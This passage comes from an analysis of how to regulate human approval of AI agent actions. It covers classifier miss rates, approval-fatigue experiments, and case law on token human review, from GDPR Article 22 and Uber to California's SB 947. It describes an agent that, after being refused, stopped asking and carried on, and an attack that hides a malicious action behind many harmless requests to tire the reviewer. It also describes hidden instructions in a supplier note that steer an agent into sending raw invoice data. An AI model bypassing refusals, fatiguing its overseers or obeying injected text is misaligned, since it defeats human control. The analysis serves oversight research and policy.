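| 90% caught, 2% false alarms | 218 | 18 | 2 |
| Auto mode's fast stage alone | 867 | 19 | 1 |
| Auto mode's two stages | 57 | 17 | 3 |

At one minute per request, using the fast stage alone would take more than 14 hours of staff time a day, while using both stages would take less than one hour. The extra 13 hours would put about two more harmful actions in front of a person. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm those actions would do, which an error rate doesn't measure.

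### When a missed action breaks the law

Legislators have to decide whether a missed action is itself a breach. Under a strict rule, the shop breaks the law whenever an action in the protected class goes ahead without approval. Under a duty of care, it breaks the law only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, for example by never testing its sorting step.

Under a strict rule, a payment above the legal threshold needs approval even when it is harmless. OpenAI's confirmation rates measure how often a model asks for confirmation when a policy requires it, which is close to what a strict rule demands. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode flags actions that are dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. It might correctly classify a large supplier payment as safe and let it through without approval. Anthropic would count that decision as a success, but the shop would have broken the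 law.

A strict rule is fair when ordinary software can identify the actions it covers without error. The payment system records the amount and whether the shop has paid the account before, so the shop has no excuse for failing to send a payment above $5,000 for approval. A strict rule is much harsher when identifying those actions takes judgement. If the law required approval for any email that wrongly discloses personal details, the shop would break it every few days even with an excellent classifier. A duty of care suits that case better, though it gives less protection to the customer whose details were disclosed. One statute could apply a strict rule to actions that a machine can identify from recorded facts and a duty of care to the rest.

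### Who sets the accepted error rate?

If the law doesn't specify an error rate, the software supplier in effect chooses one. Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate in auto mode in exchange for fewer interruptions, and said that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. A shop that installed a similar product would inherit its supplier's choice, perhaps without knowing it. Customers can also change auto mode's lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions, so they can make the sorting looser than the supplier intended.

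A regulator could set a maximum miss rate instead, as EU payment law sets a maximum fraud rate for banks that want to skip authentication. The regulator would also have to specify the test. The same version of auto mode missed 5.7 per cent of the artificial leaks and 17 per cent of the real actions, so it would pass a 10 per cent limit on one test and fail it on the other. Miss rates can also differ between types of action. OpenAI's models ask before nearly every financial transaction but miss about one in 16 of the cases in the general test. A single rate for all actions would be too crude, because an average could hide a poor result on a small but dangerous category.

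Checking compliance after deployment is harder still. The shop can count false alarms because a person looks at every flagged action, but nobody looks at the rest. Two of the 9,782 actions that the sorting step lets through each day are harmful. An auditor who examined 500 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about once every ten days, and would need months to estimate the miss rate with any confidence. Planting known test cases is quicker, but it underestimates the miss rate if the test cases are easier to recognise than real mistakes.

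### Why a firm might flag too much or too little

At a wage of $30 an hour, a one-minute review costs the shop 50 cents. If a fraudulent payment would cost the shop $18,000 and a reviewer would always notice the fraud, a review pays for itself whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 36,000. If an email discloses a customer's details, the shop might lose only $50 in staff time and goodwill, even if the customer suffers much more. Reviewing an email then pays for itself only if the chance of a disclosure is above 1 in 100. Left to itself, the shop would check payments thoroughly and emails hardly at all, although emails account for eight of its 20 harmful actions and supplier payments for four.

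Penalties can instead push the shop to ask for more approvals. If each unapproved high-impact action carried a $10,000 fine, it would make financial sense for the shop to send a person any action with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being high-impact. Where the definition is vague, that could be almost every action. The shop could also point to a signature if something went wrong. But the extra requests would make it harder for the approver to spot the harmful ones.

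Suppliers have their own reason to flag fewer actions, because customers pay for agents that finish work without interruption. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that its business users complete about 25 per cent more code changes with it. Liability can also discourage flagging. If an employee approves a harmful action, the log contains a warning that the shop ignored, but there is no such record if the sorting step never flagged the action. A court that treated the first case as carelessness and the second as bad luck would reward the shop for using a less sensitive sorting step. To avoid this, a law could require the deployer to keep records of how it chose and tested the sorting step, and treat missing records as evidence against the deployer.

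## What happens when a person must approve hundreds of requests?

The shop's sorting step sends a person about 218 requests a day, 18 of them for harmful actions. Reviewing them all takes 1.8 hours at 30 seconds each, or more than seven hours at two minutes each. Thirty seconds is enough to read an amount and a payee, but comparing an account number with the supplier's contract could easily take two minutes. Even if the shop pays for the time, it can't be sure the person will stay attentive. In the largest experiment so far, people answering one routine request after another approved most of the dangerous ones.

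### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and allowed or refused its commands as prompts appeared. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, but only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

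Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic's breakdown shows how the refusals and blocks overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers in this study refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which is weak support for the common argument that human approval catches things software misses. The argument may hold better for someone who knows the system well, such as a finance clerk who remembers that a supplier changed banks last month.

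Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session to about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

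Suppose the shop's approver does as well as the average tester. The sorting step holds 90 per cent of the day's 20 harmful actions, or 18. The approver refuses 13.6 per cent of those, which is between two and three, and releases more than 15. Together they stop about 12 per cent of the harmful actions. The approver would still be useful for releasing the 200 harmless actions that the sorting step had held by mistake.

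### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

With 1,053 testers, the true rate for people like them is probably between 12 and 16 per cent. A bigger concern than chance is that the testers had little reason to care what happened. The code was not theirs, and a tester who assumed the test environment contained nothing valuable might reasonably have approved a command to delete it. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

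Anthropic sells the alternative to human approval and published the study to explain why it was making that alternative the default. The test may also have favoured the classifier, because it used clearly dangerous commands, the kind the classifier's blocking rules describe. The classifier missed 11 per cent in this test, compared with 17 per cent of the real cases in Anthropic's earlier test. But that advantage would not explain why so few people refused.

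People who own the code might refuse dangerous commands much more often than the testers did. Even if they were three times as likely to refuse, they would catch only 41 per cent of the commands, less than half the classifier's rate. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted the finding in a blog post on 8 August 2026 and called confirmation fatigue "real". He also noted that auto mode had missed 11 per cent of the commands, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

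### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent it reported in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this because nearly all the requests are probably harmless, which also makes a low override rate hard to interpret. Of the shop's 218 requests, a perfect approver would approve 92 per cent and an approver with the testers' catch rate would approve 99 per cent.

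Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. People often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. It does show that users of the same product can give considered answers when asked a different kind of question.

The 97 per cent figure covers only the prompts that still appear. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a system command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The share of users who had written their own rules for allowing commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. The Decoder reported that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced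 users did so more often.

In its last comparison, Anthropic examined actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

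This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. A developer might keep manual approval on for work with a live database and use auto mode for a hobby project, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode, which Anthropic did not publish. If, for example, they flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would turn up in about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order.

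### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue, which builds up over many requests, could produce results like these. So could automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes because it has usually been right, which can affect even the first request of the day.

In Anthropic's experiment, fatigue seems to have been the smaller problem. Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and that share rose by only about 12 percentage points later on. Automation bias could explain much of the early failure, but so could indifference to someone else's code or difficulty understanding the commands. A law could limit fatigue by capping the number of requests each approver handles, but on these figures a cap alone would raise the share of dangerous commands caught to about 17 per cent at best.

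Better agents could make automation bias worse. If the shop's agent improved until only one request in 200 was harmful, the approver would see weeks of evidence that approving is safe. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to AI agents an argument that psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. A clerk who used to enter every payment might recognise a wrong account number, but one who has only approved payments for a year probably would not. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents gradually weakens the overseer. Their position paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and does not measure how approvers' skills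 change.

People ignored repeated warnings long before there were AI agents. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. The Joint Commission, which accredits American healthcare organisations, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85 to 99 per cent of hospital alarm signals needed no action and that staff could become desensitised to them. But Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that users clicked past only 33 per cent of the Firefox browser's warnings about insecure connections, compared with 70 per cent of Chrome's. Design probably accounts for some of that difference, which is a reason not to treat 13.6 per cent as a fixed limit on human attention.

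People can also fail to notice a dangerous agent when there are no permission prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly turned against them, and only 8.6 per cent noticed.

### Damage reports and developers' own accounts

In many incidents, nobody reviewed the harmful action before it happened. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of user review contributed to the harm in 105 of their 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports involved both problems.

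The two problems are connected, because people who see hundreds of uninformative prompts have good reason to turn them off. One user of the programming agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 per cent of the project. A law that required approval but let users switch it off would not have prevented this. We can't tell from the reports how often human approval works, because few people post about a deletion they refused.

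*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among developers. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |
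| Believe they read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permissions and prefer to decide each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In the interviews, developers gave some of the reasons. One said that approval defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and only tested the result. A third refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The developer could not tell whether it had found a permitted route or a way round the refusals.

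The answers are self-reported by volunteers, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. If three-quarters of developers do check dangerous requests closely, it is surprising that so few of Anthropic's testers refused one. One explanation is that a person has to read a request to notice that it is dangerous. A clerk who skims 200 refunds will not slow down for the fraudulent one unless something on the screen makes it look different.

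*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites similar findings from other research on developers. In interviews, 17 developers described oversight mainly as spot checks, and in a small study, four engineers became less engaged as a task went on. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If the shop's clerk has approved the same supplier 40 times, the clerk may trust the supplier or may have stopped reading the requests.

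### When more requests make an agent less safe

If attention runs out, sending more requests to a person can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability falls as the number of requests grows:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, and *C* is the number they can handle before getting tired. When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 requests, and a fifth from 65 requests onwards.

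Turan applied the model to 125 programming actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A software guard gave each action a risk score and either allowed it or sent it to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through if the guard sent everything, compared with 42 per cent if it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. The guard missed some dangerous actions, but the reviewer was fresher and caught more of the rest. With a capacity of 50, sending 72 per cent of the actions worked best.

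This is a model, not a trial with people, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The percentages also depend on an unusually difficult set of actions. In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers refused only 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early on.

However, a rough calculation with Anthropic's figures gives a similar pattern. Suppose one approver at the shop refuses 17 per cent of the harmful actions among the first 50 requests each day and 5 per cent of the harmful actions among later requests, and that harmful actions are spread evenly through the day. How many harmful actions the approver refuses depends on which sorting step the shop uses.

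| Sorting step | Requests per day | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's two stages | 57 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 90% caught, 2% false alarms | 218 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Auto mode's fast stage alone | 867 | 19 | 1.1 |

The fast stage alone sends the approver two more harmful actions than the two stages together, but the approver refuses fewer than half as many. A law that defines "high-impact" more broadly could therefore reduce protection unless the deployer also hires more approvers. Four people with about 55 requests each would refuse 2.9 of the 18 harmful actions among the 218 requests, about twice as many as one person would. The calculation assumes that an approver's attention drops suddenly at the fiftieth request and recovers fully by the next morning. Real attention probably declines more gradually, and habits may carry over from the previous day.

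An attacker can also tire an approver on purpose. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the guard sends 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. If the guard sends only 26 per cent, the attack fails until the attacker uses about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster might try this at the shop by asking for dozens of small, legitimate refunds to a different card before asking for the fraudulent one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it.

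### Requests that people can understand

People judge requests much better when the request explains what will happen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with actions that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a short prompt gives the approver no reason to refuse.

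Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
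| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last display would show the reviewer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from simply providing the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence might be due to chance, because only 20 people used each display. When the violation depended on several linked steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and reviewers approved seven of 30 malicious requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

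Better displays also have drawbacks. If the shop's approver refused 14.2 per cent of the 200 harmless requests, about 28 legitimate refunds, emails and payments a day would not go through. Participants found the two fullest displays much more demanding than the short description, so an approver might tire of them sooner. The approver also has to trust whoever wrote the explanation. Hossain and colleagues take the explanation from a separate record of what the agent did and let the reviewer inspect the evidence, but they did not test whether reviewers would notice a false summary.

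More information can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Plain wording seems to help people without technical training. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven, and took about 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

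Participants also distinguished between the seven actions. Only 12 per cent blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 79 per cent blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Someone who clicked without reading would not produce this pattern. Some of the approvals were also not really mistakes, because a user might welcome an unrequested call. Participants' sense of control did not reliably reflect how well they were doing. They reported high control under all three approval systems that Yan tested, including one that blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour than approval of every action.

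### Rare requests with good explanations

The shop's results depend heavily on which of these studies best predicts its approver's catch rate. In this table, the sorting step still catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions.

| Source of the human catch rate | Human catch rate | Harmful actions stopped per day | Share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 2.4 | 12% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.1 | 41% |
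| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 10.7 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 75.8% | 13.6 | 68% |

The studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell which differences explain the range of results. Anthropic's testers were busy with another task, saw one dangerous request among many, and had to judge the text of a command. Participants in the other two studies made only 12 or 18 decisions, had no other task, and should have refused between a third and a half of the requests. Someone who refuses requests that often will look carefully at the next one.

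None of the studies tested a dangerous request that was rare but clearly explained. Research on visual search suggests that rarity alone makes a target easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment with simulated baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when one bag in 100 did. The participants were looking for a target, and an approver who expects every request to be routine might do worse.

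The experiment by Hossain and colleagues allows a rough guess at the missing result. The odds of refusing a malicious request were almost four times as high with the fullest display as with the short description. If a good explanation had the same effect on Anthropic's testers, their catch rate would rise from 13.6 to about 38 per cent, and the shop would stop about a third of its harmful actions. But an explanation helps only if the approver reads it, and after 200 routine requests the approver may read only the supplier's name.

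It is also unclear how well people review a small number of requests about something they are responsible for. Suppose a finance clerk reviews 20 large payments a day for approval, sees each new account number next to the one on file, and has to answer for any money that goes missing. None of these experiments resembles that job closely enough to predict what share of bad payments the clerk would catch.

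## When does the law treat an approval as a real decision?

If a statute requires only that a person approve payments, a clerk who approves one without reading it complies. Courts and regulators have faced this problem in decisions about loans, jobs and homes, where a person was formally involved but may have contributed nothing. They have mostly asked whether the person had the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome, and whether the organisation could prove it.

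### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

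Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that the article no longer applies. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The involvement must be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

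Article 22 would cover few of the shop agent's actions, because a payment to a supplier company or a change to a stock record isn't a decision about an individual. But a law on agent approvals would need the same distinction between real and token human involvement.

### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether Article 22 applied to the score itself.

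In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading of "decision" would leave a gap. The agency would escape Article 22 because it only prepared the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

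An organisation therefore can't assume that the steps before a human's final approval count only as preparation. If an agent recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer follows such recommendations almost every time, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. The judgment sets no threshold for how often the officer must follow them. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders depended on the score.

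A high rate of agreement, like the 97 per cent approval rate among Claude Code's users, doesn't show whether anyone examined the files, so a court would need other evidence.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch courts had to look for evidence of a real human decision when drivers challenged the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola over automated management, fines and dismissals. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It maintained that its software only flagged suspected fraud and that two employees from its risk team then reviewed each case under set protocols, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that these decisions were not fully automated, as EU Law Analysis (2021) reports, and denied the drivers an explanation of the algorithm. In the parallel Ola case, however, the court ordered Ola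 to explain the logic behind one automated decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on Uber's dismissals on 4 April 2023. It found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. An account from the drivers' side in the AI Incident Database gives some of the reasons. Employees in Kraków took the decisions remotely, the drivers had no chance to be heard, and Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. (One summary, WageIndicator's *April 2023*, reports that the reviews were meaningful, but that was the 2021 finding. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) confirms the reversal.)

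According to these accounts, having a second reviewer did not help Uber, because the court wanted to know what the reviewers did and what they knew. Uber also lost because it lacked evidence. If a company can't show who its approvers are and what they understand, a court may treat their approvals as if they had never happened.

Both companies had also argued that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court found this secrecy disproportionate, given how unexplained dismissals affected the drivers. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber didn't comply fully and a court later imposed the penalties.

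In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

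This Uber case was simpler than the one in 2023. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or removed them for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French authority CNIL. Regulators can use a company's own records to establish that nobody reviewed a decision, but showing that somebody reviewed it badly takes much more work.

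### Three statutory tests

Newer laws try to spell out the difference between a real decision and a token approval. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows most solely automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, provided the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result. British companies therefore have less reason than EU companies to add a token reviewer.

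California's privacy agency wrote a more exact definition in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027 for significant decisions about matters such as credit, housing, jobs and healthcare. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must:

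- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

An inspector could check all three for a finance clerk at the shop by testing the clerk's knowledge, looking at which documents the clerk opened, and asking what happened after past refusals. The definition still sets no minimum amount of analysis.

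The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies that organise work through an app, such as Uber, to have a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. That wording alone wouldn't stop a manager from approving a list of terminations without considering them, but other provisions partly address this. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override the system. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Workers can demand written reasons and a review, which makes it harder to defend a decision that nobody thought about. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

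### SB 947: independent evidence that became optional

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027 (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. No other US state bans sole reliance in this way, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

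An earlier version of the bill, analysed in June in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The enacted text lets the reviewer use the data "collected or used to produce" the system's output instead, and makes personnel files, witness interviews and other outside evidence optional. When the Senate passed the bill, McNerney, who also wrote this one, promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), but his office promised only "verification" in its release on the final version. Khan's description of SB 947 as a law that makes employers gather their own evidence therefore fits the earlier version better than the enacted one.

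Some advice to employers about SB 947 is out of date. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) says the reviewer must use information from outside the system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) correctly says the system's own data can be enough.

Suppose the shop's software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for 12 late arrivals. A manager opens the attendance log, counts 12 and signs. This check would catch a counting error by the software. But if a faulty badge reader recorded the worker as late, the manager would confirm the error, because the log and the recommendation both rely on that reader. Talking to the worker's supervisor might have revealed the problem. But some decisions have no independent evidence to check, and a strict rule requiring it would stop an employer from acting on accurate data.

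The final law also covers fewer people. The June version protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", the usual word for closing a driver's account. The enacted duties apply to the discipline and termination of employees, which probably excludes most ride-hailing drivers, the group whose cases led to the Dutch rulings. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's opponents.

SB 947 is stronger on proof than on enforcement. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. A similar rule for agents would help considerably, because only the deployer has the approval records. The bill's civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature removed a provision allowing workers to sue for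 damages themselves. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can still take employers to court.

SB 947's predecessor, SB 7, never became law, although MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* describes what appears to be SB 7 as one of the bills Newsom signed. The Assembly committee quotes Newsom's veto message of 13 October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported the veto that day, and the last entry in FastDemocracy's *SB 7* history is "Veto sustained" on 2 March 2026.

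In the message, Newsom complained of "unfocused notification requirements" and a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, but did not object to human review. McNerney dropped both provisions from SB 947. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, arguing that it regulated even low-risk tools and that any misstep would lead to costly litigation.

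### 10,000 affidavits a month

When people have to approve a large volume of documents, they may sign without checking them, as happened at American mortgage companies after the housing crash of 2008. In many states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home must give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knows the facts of the debt. After the crash, companies needed enormous numbers of these. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute of every working day. He hadn't personally checked most of what they contained. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

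In 2010 a judge in Maine found that a lender had submitted one of Stephan's affidavits in bad faith. The judge set aside the ruling that relied on it and awarded the homeowner legal costs. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, covering robo-signing and other abuses. Besides requiring truthful affidavits, the settlement required servicers to give staff reasonable time to verify documents and barred bonuses that encouraged haste.

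Many of the homeowners had missed their payments, so a careful signer would often have reached the same result. The courts still cared, because the signature was supposed to be evidence. Each affidavit also contained a sworn claim to know the facts, which prosecutors and homeowners could show to be false. An approval law might not provide a claim to test, because a person who clicks "Allow" doesn't state that they know the facts. If the shop's clerk had to state "I compared this account number with the supplier's contract", an inspector could check whether the clerk had opened the contract.

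### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the diagnoses for which Cigna considered them acceptable, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

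Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. This defence has some merit, because if a plan excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who studies the file for ten minutes will reach the same result as the software. But whether a test was medically necessary can depend on facts that a diagnosis code leaves out.

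Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The company's plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge was not persuaded that approving the software's results in bulk met that requirement. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. But an insurer could still have a licensed doctor spend 1.2 seconds on each denial unless regulators also examine how the doctor works.

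### What an inspector could measure

An inspector at the shop could start with the log of approvals, since time, refusals and workload should all be there.

A very short decision time is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, because nobody can compare two account numbers in 1.2 seconds. A long one is weak evidence of careful review, since the clerk may have left the request open during lunch. Inspectors should look at the whole distribution of times because an average can hide rubber-stamping. If a clerk approves 90 requests in two seconds each and leaves ten open for about three minutes, the average is 20 seconds, while the median is two. Inspectors should also check whether the clerk opened the invoice, because a deployer could lengthen every decision by disabling the "Allow" button for 20 seconds.

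A low refusal rate, which Singapore's framework treats as a warning sign, is weak evidence of poor review when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, there is an 82 per cent chance that a batch of 200 contains none. But when one in 12 is harmful, as at the shop, approving 200 in a row is strong evidence that the reviewer is missing harmful requests.

Turning the refusal rate into a target would be a mistake. Of the shop's 218 daily requests, 18 are harmful, so a perfect approver would refuse 8.3 per cent. But if a regulator required every approver to refuse at least 8 per cent, a clerk could meet the quota by refusing 18 requests at random.

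| Approver | Refusal rate | Harmful actions refused, of 18 | Harmless actions refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 8.3% | 18 | 0 |
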